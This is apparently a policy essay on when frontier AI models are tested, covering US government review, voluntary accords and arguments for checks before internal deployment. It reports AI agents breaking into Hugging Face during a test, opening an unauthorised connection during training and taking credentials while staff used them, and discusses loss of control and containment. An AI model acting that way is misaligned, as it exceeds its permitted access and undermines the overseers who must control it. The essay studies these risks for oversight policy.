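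Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause under which the order cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance. But *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. That description is plausible because in June, ten days after the order, the government issued the export-control directive that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market. A company that saw this may not regard a government invitation as entirely voluntary.

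CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that officials completed the framework in August but did not publish it. The framework was still unpublished when Conner wrote on 13 October. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both helps to set the standard and judges whether a model meets it, with no outsider able to catch errors. It recommends using federally funded research centres as assessors, since they don't depend on money from the developers they would examine. Some secrecy is hard to avoid in a test of hacking ability, because a published test would show attackers what to look for. The rules for choosing trusted partners are also secret, but that reason doesn't apply to them.

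The government's testing centre, CAISI, examines models under separate voluntary agreements with major developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). These tests also come before release and focus on computer security and biological and chemical weapons. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on AI safety (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The accord is also voluntary. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

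### The case against waiting for release

METR's January 2025 post *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that a powerful model creates risks as soon as a company has it. Somebody may steal the weights, an employee may misuse the model, or the model may pursue aims that nobody intended. A test shortly before release comes too late for all of these risks. METR wanted developers to test models before using them internally, to forecast a model's abilities before training it, and to tell outsiders more about the models they had.

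Three months later Apollo Research made a broader argument in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025). A company's most valuable use for a very capable model may be to build the next one. If its researchers hand over more and more of that work to AI, progress could speed up inside the company without the public or the government noticing. Apollo warned that people could lose control of such systems, or that a single company could gain enormous power without the usual checks. It proposed rules on which employees and systems may use a model and for what purpose, a board to oversee internal deployment, and confidential reporting to governments.

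At the time these were mostly arguments about what might happen. By July 2026, when Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn wrote that release was no longer the important barrier, there were real cases in which a check on release day could not have helped. OpenAI's agents had just broken into Hugging Face during a test. The ROME agent had opened its unauthorised connection during training, and early versions of Mythos Preview had taken credentials during use by staff.

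Hobbhahn's statement is right about harm that a model does by itself, but too strong about harm in general. Release is still an important barrier to misuse, because that is when strangers get the model. If the developer releases the weights openly, it also cannot take them back afterward. The threats that METR found most often in company frameworks were biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. The first two largely concern what users might do, which helps explain why the frameworks put so much emphasis on release.

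### Replies about cost, timing and secrecy

Testing earlier means testing more often, and good tests take a long time. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report on the practices of the large developers in this industry body, automated tests are quick but often give an incomplete picture, while work with human experts takes much longer and is more convincing. Fully assessing five snapshots one after another, at 20 business days each, would take 20 weeks.

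But developers don't need to treat every snapshot alike, and could run cheap tests throughout training and bring in experts when the results change sharply. The Forum suggests one measure that is available almost from the start: perplexity on scientific or technical text, which measures how well the model predicts such writing. The high cost of testing can also push developers towards worse solutions. Axios reported that when Chris Canal of EquiStamp explained what unpublished software flaws would cost for a harder hacking test, one frontier company told him that its model could search the open internet for new ones. That would save money, but it would give a model under test the live internet connection that caused so much trouble that summer.

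A second reply is that early snapshots are immature. The Forum points out that testing a model before fine-tuning may reveal little, since the model may not follow instructions well enough to demonstrate its capabilities. A low score at that stage therefore doesn't show that the finished model is safe. But a high score is informative at any stage, and some early snapshots of Claude 4 did better on dangerous tasks than later ones, so early tests are still worth running as a warning.

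Companies also worry about leaks, since an outsider who tests a model in training may learn when a product is coming. California's confidential summaries are one way around this, and embedding outside evaluators in the company is another. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who have access similar to employees'. They could see a model long before its release, without waiting for the company to send them a snapshot. But they would depend on the company for access even more than ordinary testers do, so it would matter a lot whether they were free to publish unwelcome findings.

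The best argument for leaving the main check until later is that limited use reveals things that tests do not, a lesson OpenAI drew from its long-running model. If a demanding check had to come before any use, the examiners would not have that evidence. The Forum also expects developers to learn from earlier models in real use.

This is a reason to begin with narrow access, but it doesn't justify giving a new model full access to the company's systems on the first day. A small group can use the model behind a network barrier after a short check, and the company can ask for more evidence before each further connection. The amount of testing would then depend on what the model will be able to reach, which most current rules don't consider. This scheme still relies on the barrier. Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, told Axios that earlier testing, tighter sandboxes and monitoring all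 help, but that it is hard to build a secure box for something much smarter than its builders.

The companies' own proposals for legislation differ on when the rules would apply. OpenAI wants CAISI testing to be mandatory for the most powerful models before release, The Decoder reported in June. This would make the existing check compulsory without changing when it happens. Amodei's outline for a federal law also includes testing and auditing, but adds embedded evaluators and limits on how fast AI may be used to improve AI. Both additions would apply while a model is still inside the company.
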